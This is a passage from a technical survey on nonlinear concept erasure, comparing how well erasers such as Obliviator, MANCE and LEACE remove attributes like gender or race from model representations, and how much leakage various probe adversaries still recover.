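The bounds were looser for tasks that the tree had not been trained on. Across five such tasks, the certified bounds were between 0.12 and 0.57 for representations on which a classifier's measured gap was at most 0.05. Accuracy was also lower on some of these tasks. With a permitted gap of 0.20, the best classifier for one task reached 69.8% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for another method without such a certificate.

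The main limitation is that R, with k possible outputs, can carry at most log₂ k bits. One of the income representations had six cells, so it kept at most 2.6 bits about each person. That can be enough for a yes-or-no prediction, but it is far too little to replace a language model's internal vectors. The counting procedure works for any eraser with finitely many outputs, including a neural network with outputs rounded to k values.

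*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* avoids this restriction and lets the user choose both the permitted unfairness and the confidence level. Its method trains an eraser and an adversary on one part of the data, then uses the rest to calculate a confidence bound on the adversary's success. If the bound is too high, the method returns no eraser. The guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, but in practice the adversary is a network trained by gradient descent, which may fail to detect some of the remaining information about the concept.

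### Added noise

Adding Gaussian noise makes R's density smooth, so leakage becomes easier to estimate. *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019) considers distributions whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. It compares the true distribution with the sample after adding the same Gaussian noise to both, and proves that the TV distance between them shrinks in proportion to

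cᵈ / √n

where d is the dimension and c is a constant. Since an auditor can apply this to each concept group, halving the error in an estimate of TV takes about four times as much data in any dimension.

The difficulty is now the size of cᵈ. In 768 dimensions, reducing this expression to 0.1 would take about 430 million examples if c were 1.01 and more than 10⁶⁵ if c were 1.1. Adding more noise relative to the spread of the data can reduce c, but it also removes more information.

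With enough noise, a designer needs no data at all. Suppose no two inputs are more than a distance D apart, which the designer can enforce by moving outlying vectors inwards. After adding noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, the TV distance between any two concept groups is at most

2Φ(D/2σ) − 1

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. This is the TV distance between the noisy versions of two inputs that are D apart. To keep it at or below 0.1, σ has to be about 4D, so the noise in each coordinate is four times as large as the greatest distance in the data.

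The earlier example with the four points (±1, ±1) shows how much a designer gains from knowing the distribution. The last column gives the best accuracy for predicting the first coordinate from R.

| What the designer knows | Eraser | TV between concept groups | Accuracy for the first coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the greatest distance between inputs | Noise with σ = 11.3 | At most 0.1 | 54% |
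| The full distribution | Noise with σ = 2.5 | 0.1 | 66% |
| The full distribution | Keep the first coordinate, drop the second | 0 | 100% |

The noise in the first row is so damaging because it hides every possible concept equally, including the first coordinate, which the task needs.

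## What stronger adversaries recover in experiments

Nobody knows the exact distribution of a real language model's vectors, so researchers test erasers by training adversaries on the erased vectors. If one adversary beats the constant guess on new examples, that proves R leaks information about the concept. An adversary's failure doesn't prove that R leaks nothing, because another adversary can succeed on the same vectors.

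### Fresh classifiers and other kernels

Adversarial training, an early approach to nonlinear erasure, trains an eraser alongside an adversary, a neural network that learns to predict the concept while the eraser learns to prevent it. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg trained a new classifier on the finished representations, and it recovered attributes that the training adversary could not. Simai and colleagues cite this result as evidence that success against the training adversary does not mean the concept has been removed. The new classifier has an advantage because the representation no longer changes while it learns, so later studies also train their test adversaries after the eraser is finished.

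Ravfogel and colleagues tested kernelized erasure on gender in GloVe word vectors. Before erasure, classifiers with any of their kernels could tell male-biased from female-biased words with over 99% accuracy. The table shows the average accuracy of three kinds of adversary after erasure.

| Kernel used for erasure | Same kernel, same settings | Same type of kernel, other settings | Neural network |
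|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 96% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 94% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 49% | 97% |

The neural network had a single hidden layer, and it reached 97% whichever kernel the eraser used. Ravfogel and colleagues had hypothesised that some kernel would capture gender completely, so that erasing with it would stop every adversary. They found no such kernel, and mixtures of kernels did no better. Changing a kernel's settings changes its features, so the guarantee doesn't cover an adversary with even slightly different settings.

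The same vectors did better on a word association test, which measures whether male names lie closer than female names to the names of scientific rather than artistic fields. The score fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 for every kernel, including the linear one. A designer who measured only this score would have missed that a small neural network could still recover gender almost perfectly.

### Ten adversaries instead of one

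Akbari and colleagues attacked each representation with ten adversaries and reported the highest accuracy. Three were neural networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, trained from different random starts. The other seven were support vector machines, classifiers that fit a wide-margin boundary between the groups. Their Gaussian kernel widths and penalties for training errors varied.

The tests covered *Bias in Bios* and two collections of tweets, DIAL-Mention and DIAL-Sentiment. Each tweet is labeled as African-American English or Standard American English, and the researchers use this dialect label as a stand-in for race. The task in DIAL-Mention is to predict whether a tweet mentions another user, and in DIAL-Sentiment whether its sentiment is happy or sad.

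None of the earlier erasers in the comparison removed the concept completely. The table shows how many percentage points above the constant guess the adversaries scored on the best of these erasers.

| Dataset and concept | BERT fine-tuned for the task, task labels available | Original BERT, no task labels |
|---|---|---|
| *Bias in Bios*, gender | 14 | 8 |
| DIAL-Mention, race | 12 | 12 |
| DIAL-Sentiment, race | 13 | 9 |

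The two dialects are equally common in DIAL-Mention, so an accuracy 12 points above the 50% expected from guessing means that the total variation (TV) distance between the groups is at least about 0.24. An untested adversary might be more accurate.

All ten adversaries ended close to chance against Obliviator on all three datasets. Akbari and colleagues measured leakage and task accuracy after every round, which gives a curve of one against the other. At each level of leakage, Obliviator kept more task accuracy than the earlier erasers. It lost little task accuracy on the tweets when it could use task labels.

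Removing the last of the leakage took Obliviator most of its running time. On BERT vectors of biographies, without profession labels, it took 22 seconds to lower the accuracy of gender prediction from 99.4% to 70%, but 324 seconds to lower it from 60% to chance.

Akbari and colleagues also use the adversaries to decide when to stop erasing. They continue the rounds until the best of the ten probes performs close to chance, so a leak that all ten miss would not prolong the erasure. Reaching chance is still an achievement, since the earlier erasers did not reach it, but the final score partly reflects the stopping rule.

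### Neural networks at chance, a kernel classifier at 80%

Akbari and colleagues also tried a simplified eraser, a network with four hidden layers that they trained on Obliviator's loss without the repeated rounds. On its output, their neural-network adversaries did no better than chance, but a support vector machine with a narrow kernel was about 80% accurate.

They then reduced the number of coordinates in the vectors with the eigenvalue step that ends each of Obliviator's rounds. Neural networks trained again on the reduced vectors were about as accurate as the support vector machine.

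Once fitted, the eigenvalue step is a fixed function of R, so it cannot add information about Z. Whatever the networks found after this step was already in R when they failed to find it there. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the networks had failed mainly because R was difficult to train on. The step selects functions that have no covariance with the concept on the data used to fit it, so it is not meant to help an adversary.

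The success of the support vector machine suggests that the two groups may have formed many small, interleaved clusters in R. With a narrow kernel, the classifier's predictions depend mostly on the closest training examples, so it can separate such clusters even when a neural network may not find the boundary by gradient descent. Akbari and colleagues argue more generally that a deterministic eraser can shuffle the groups together in a way that another function can reverse, so only matching the groups' distributions removes the concept.

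If neural networks had been the only adversaries, this eraser would have appeared to be a complete success, although an accuracy of 80% on two groups of similar size implies a TV distance above 0.5. A chance-level score does not show whether R contains nothing about Z or whether the adversary missed a pattern because its architecture could not express it, training did not find it, or it had too few examples.

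Simai and colleagues report a similar case from their toxicity experiments with Qwen2.5-7B. They applied several methods that make the vectors of toxic prompts appear non-toxic, then trained new probes to predict the original toxicity. They then assumed that the adversary knows the method and inverts it where possible.

| Vectors | Probe accuracy as deployed | Probe accuracy after undoing the method |
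|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.8% | – |
| MiMiC, which matches the groups' means and covariances | 71.3% | 84.9% |
| Simai and colleagues' conversion, which has no inverse | 77.1% | 77.1% |

Undoing an invertible function adds no information, so the probes that reached 71.3%, where guessing gives 50%, had missed most of what MiMiC left behind. MiMiC looks safer than the other method when the adversary uses the vectors as they are, but it is less safe when the adversary knows the formula.

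### Newer erasers and their tests

Simai and colleagues compared their eraser with Obliviator on *Bias in Bios*, using four language models. The table gives profession accuracy at similar levels of gender leakage. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions without and with access to profession labels, which their eraser never uses.

| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
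|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.7% of the time, so gender still leaks noticeably at the point used for the LLaMA comparison. The main adversary was a neural network with five hidden layers, and its reported result is the most accurate of three training runs. The reported result for each eraser is the best of five runs, which makes the results somewhat optimistic for every method.

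They also attacked their erased BERT vectors with other types of adversary:

| Adversary | *Bias in Bios* | DIAL-Mention | DIAL-Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Network with four hidden layers | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

No type of adversary is the strongest in every case. Nearest neighbours, the simplest of the three, finds the most leakage on DIAL-Mention but does worse than a constant guess on DIAL-Sentiment. Testing with the neural network alone would have put the leakage on DIAL-Mention at about 3 points, when it is at least 7.

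*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) has the widest comparison of erasers, with 119 settings. In 39 of them, the researchers erased gender, sycophancy or safety from the vectors of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. In the other 80, they erased 40 facial attributes from image vectors, each under two choices of which attributes to preserve.

MANCE trains a neural network to predict the concept, then moves every vector a little in the direction that weakens the prediction. It moves vectors only along directions in which nearby original vectors also vary, on the theory that this does less damage to other information. Every eight rounds it trains a new network, because the old one can no longer detect the remaining information about the concept. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes the largest differences between the groups' covariances.

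Avitan and colleagues set a limit on how much accuracy may drop when predicting a preserved attribute, such as profession, and report the lowest leakage each eraser reaches within that limit. The table shows the average leakage over the text settings that stayed within the limit, in percentage points above the accuracy of a constant guess.

| Eraser | Budget of 1 point | Budget of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
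| LEACE | 18.3 | 18.6 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 0.0 |

MANCE++ stayed within a 1-point budget in 33 of the 39 settings and within a 5-point budget in 38. For gender, which is harder to erase because it correlates with profession, MANCE++ came within half a point of chance on 12 of the 13 language models under the 5-point budget, while Obliviator did so on none. A variant that didn't restrict the directions left 6 to 10 points of leakage and often exceeded the budget, which supports restricting them.

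The reported zeros may understate the leakage. Each text setting has 2,400 test examples, so a measured accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about one point. For every budget, Avitan and colleagues pick the round whose leakage on these test examples is closest to zero. Because the measurements are noisy, picking the best of many pushes the reported leakage towards zero even if some remains. Their figures for Obliviator are also inconsistent. In one table it stays within the one-point budget in 13 settings, with no leakage, but in another it stays within that budget in all 39, with the 4.3 points of leakage given above.

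All these results come from one kind of adversary, usually a network with two hidden layers of 128 units. MANCE removes what one neural network finds and is then tested with another neural network. In the kernel experiments, using the same kind of adversary for erasure and testing favoured the erasure method. A nearest-neighbour classifier or a support vector machine might find more. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that testing with a fixed probe does not guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable.

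In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) use density matching, looking for a projection after which the concept groups have the same distribution, as measured by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a Gaussian kernel. The user chooses how many directions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more of the concept but also more of the other information.

Training makes the MMD small but not zero, and Saillenfest and Lemberger warn that the groups' means may still differ enough for a linear adversary to exploit. They therefore also offer a version that first applies a form of LEACE. In Simai and colleagues' benchmark on biographies, density matching is among the erasers that either leak much more gender information or lose much more profession accuracy than the team's own eraser.

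### Leakage within task classes

All the adversaries so far see only R, but a real adversary may also know the task label. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a hospital that shares vectors of chest X-rays so that others can learn to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Doctors often treat pneumothorax with a chest tube, so the diagnosis alone is strong evidence of a tube. 88% of the images with a tube show pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without.

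He and colleagues measure success by AUROC, the probability that an attacker gives a higher score to a random image with a tube than to a random image without one. Guessing gives 0.5, and knowing only the diagnosis gives 0.886. They also compare only images with the same diagnosis to find out what the vectors reveal beyond it. The attackers are logistic regression and a neural network.

| | Original vectors | LEACE | LEACE within each diagnosis |
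|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Finding the tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Diagnosis by a linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Diagnosis by a neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the attacker still ranks an image with a tube above one without in 77% of comparisons among patients with the same diagnosis. Two common checks miss this. A linear probe scores exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as the formula guarantees. The stronger attack on all images reaches 0.804, less than the diagnosis alone would give, so the hospital might wrongly conclude that the vectors reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis. Most of the comparisons that matter in this second check are between patients with different diagnoses, and LEACE makes those harder.

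The last column of the table comes from a variant that removes differences in means separately within each diagnosis. It leaves about the same leakage among patients with the same diagnosis and restores most of the linear model's accuracy. LEACE therefore lowers the linear model's accuracy without giving extra protection among patients with the same diagnosis.

One weakness of the X-ray evidence is that each test set contains only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. He and colleagues found the same kind of leakage for 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs encoded by four image models. After LEACE, the average AUROC within task classes was 0.86 to 0.90, and the vectors retained 91.5% to 97.3% of the original leakage above chance. Linear attackers that ignored the task label scored only 0.54 to 0.55 on new photographs.

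One eraser made the leakage worse. It estimates the concept's average effect on the vectors and subtracts that effect from each example according to the example's true label. Like oracle LEACE, it can therefore add information about the concept. On the X-rays, it raised a neural network's AUROC within diagnoses by 0.07 to 0.14 compared with the original vectors.

He and colleagues tested only linear erasers, but a perfect nonlinear one would not solve the problem. If base rates of Z differ between task classes and R is still useful for the task, R cannot be independent of Z both overall and within each class. Equal base rates don't guarantee independence within classes either. Suppose Y and Z are independent coin tosses, and R records only whether they agree. R is then independent of Z, yet anyone who knows Y can work out Z from R.

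### Whether the cost comes from the model or the world

Obliviator lost less profession accuracy on vectors from DeepSeek, a language model with seven billion parameters, than on BERT vectors. When it could use profession labels, profession accuracy had fallen only mildly by the time gender accuracy reached chance. Akbari and colleagues infer that the trade-off between erasing gender and preserving profession reflects the dependencies a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a link in the real world.

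The base-rate bound supports part of this. It depends only on how professions are distributed among women and men, so it is the same for BERT and DeepSeek and cannot explain a difference between them. But it also rules out perfect profession accuracy after full erasure for any language model, however good.

The choice of eraser also matters. A profession classifier is about 80.5% accurate on the original BERT vectors and about 84.8% accurate on DeepSeek vectors. Simai and colleagues' measurements can be used to compare the losses in accuracy at similar gender leakage.

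| Eraser | Loss on BERT | Loss on DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Obliviator, best result in the comparison | about 20 points | about 15 points |
| Simai and colleagues | about 7 points | about 9 points |

DeepSeek's advantage disappears with the second eraser. Judging by these probes, most of Obliviator's loss on BERT was avoidable, so it came from the eraser rather than from BERT or the real link between gender and profession. An experiment like this gives an upper limit on the necessary loss, which a better eraser may lower. The labels give a lower limit, through the total variation (TV) distance between the distributions of women's and men's professions. This distance could be calculated directly, but neither group compares its results with it.

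Another experiment by Akbari and colleagues allows a rough comparison. They encoded the DIAL-Sentiment tweets with an older model, DeepMoji, and changed the mix of dialects within each sentiment. In the most skewed version, 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones are in African-American English. If the two sentiments are equally common, the base rate of happy tweets is 0.8 in the African-American English group and 0.2 in the other.

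The last column shows the highest accuracy that Zhao and Gordon's bound allows, given that the sentiment classifier's rate of positive predictions still differed slightly between the groups.

| Share of the more common dialect in each sentiment | Accuracy before erasure | Accuracy when race leakage is down to 55% | Highest accuracy the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 100% |
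| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% | 93% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% | 83% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% | 73% |

Erasure reduces accuracy much more as the skew increases, as expected if a link between sentiment and dialect caused the loss. But accuracy before erasure was already below the bound in every row, so none of these losses was necessary to satisfy it. The bounds assume that the test tweets have the same skew as the data used for erasure, and they would be looser if the test tweets were balanced.

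The losses may still have been unavoidable. The bound does not account for how well the vectors encode sentiment, so the true limit for these vectors may be lower. Akbari and colleagues attribute the losses to the skewed sample, which distorts the estimate of dependence that their eraser relies on. The DeepMoji vectors might also mix sentiment and dialect so that no eraser could separate them, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

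### Larger adversaries and more data

Larger adversaries are not always stronger. When Akbari and colleagues repeated their tests with a network of five hidden layers and with random forests of 100 decision trees, both detected less leakage than the original ten adversaries. But when Simai and colleagues searched for a strong probe, a network with five hidden layers performed best.

Akbari and colleagues also tested whether the larger network could memorise the gender labels of its training examples. By the end of erasure, its accuracy on those examples was close to chance. They take this as evidence that the groups overlap, and trust it more than two-dimensional plots of the vectors, which often distort distances. But a network that is hard to train would give the same result, as their own support vector machine case illustrates. They also concede that a flexible enough classifier could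 memorise almost anything when there are finitely many examples in many dimensions, so the result depends on choosing a network of reasonable flexibility.

Neither these studies nor those by Avitan et al. and He et al. increase the adversary's size and training data together over a wide range. In *MANCE*, the adversary trains on up to 7,200 examples for each text setting and on 1,200 for each face attribute. The results therefore do not show whether leakage would stay at zero if the adversary or its training set were a hundred times larger.

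Simai and colleagues varied the amount of data in a permutation test based on HSIC. They drew 20 separate samples of held-out tweets and tested each at the 5% level. If R were independent of race, the test would reject independence for about one sample in 20 at any sample size.

| Vectors | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT, either dataset | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
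| Erased, DIAL-Mention | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Erased, DIAL-Sentiment | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The erased vectors look independent of race with 1,000 tweets per sample, but with 5,000 the test detects dependence in at least half of the samples. It also detects dependence on DIAL-Sentiment, where none of the three additional adversaries beat a constant guess by more than a point. The two dialects are not equally common in that dataset, so an adversary's accuracy can stay close to that of a constant guess even when the vectors still carry information about race.

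The remaining dependence is small. On held-out data, HSIC was at least 84 times lower than for the original vectors on DIAL-Mention and at least 67 times lower on DIAL-Sentiment. The HSIC that chance alone produces shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so an auditor needs on the order of 70 to 80 times as many tweets to detect the remaining dependence.
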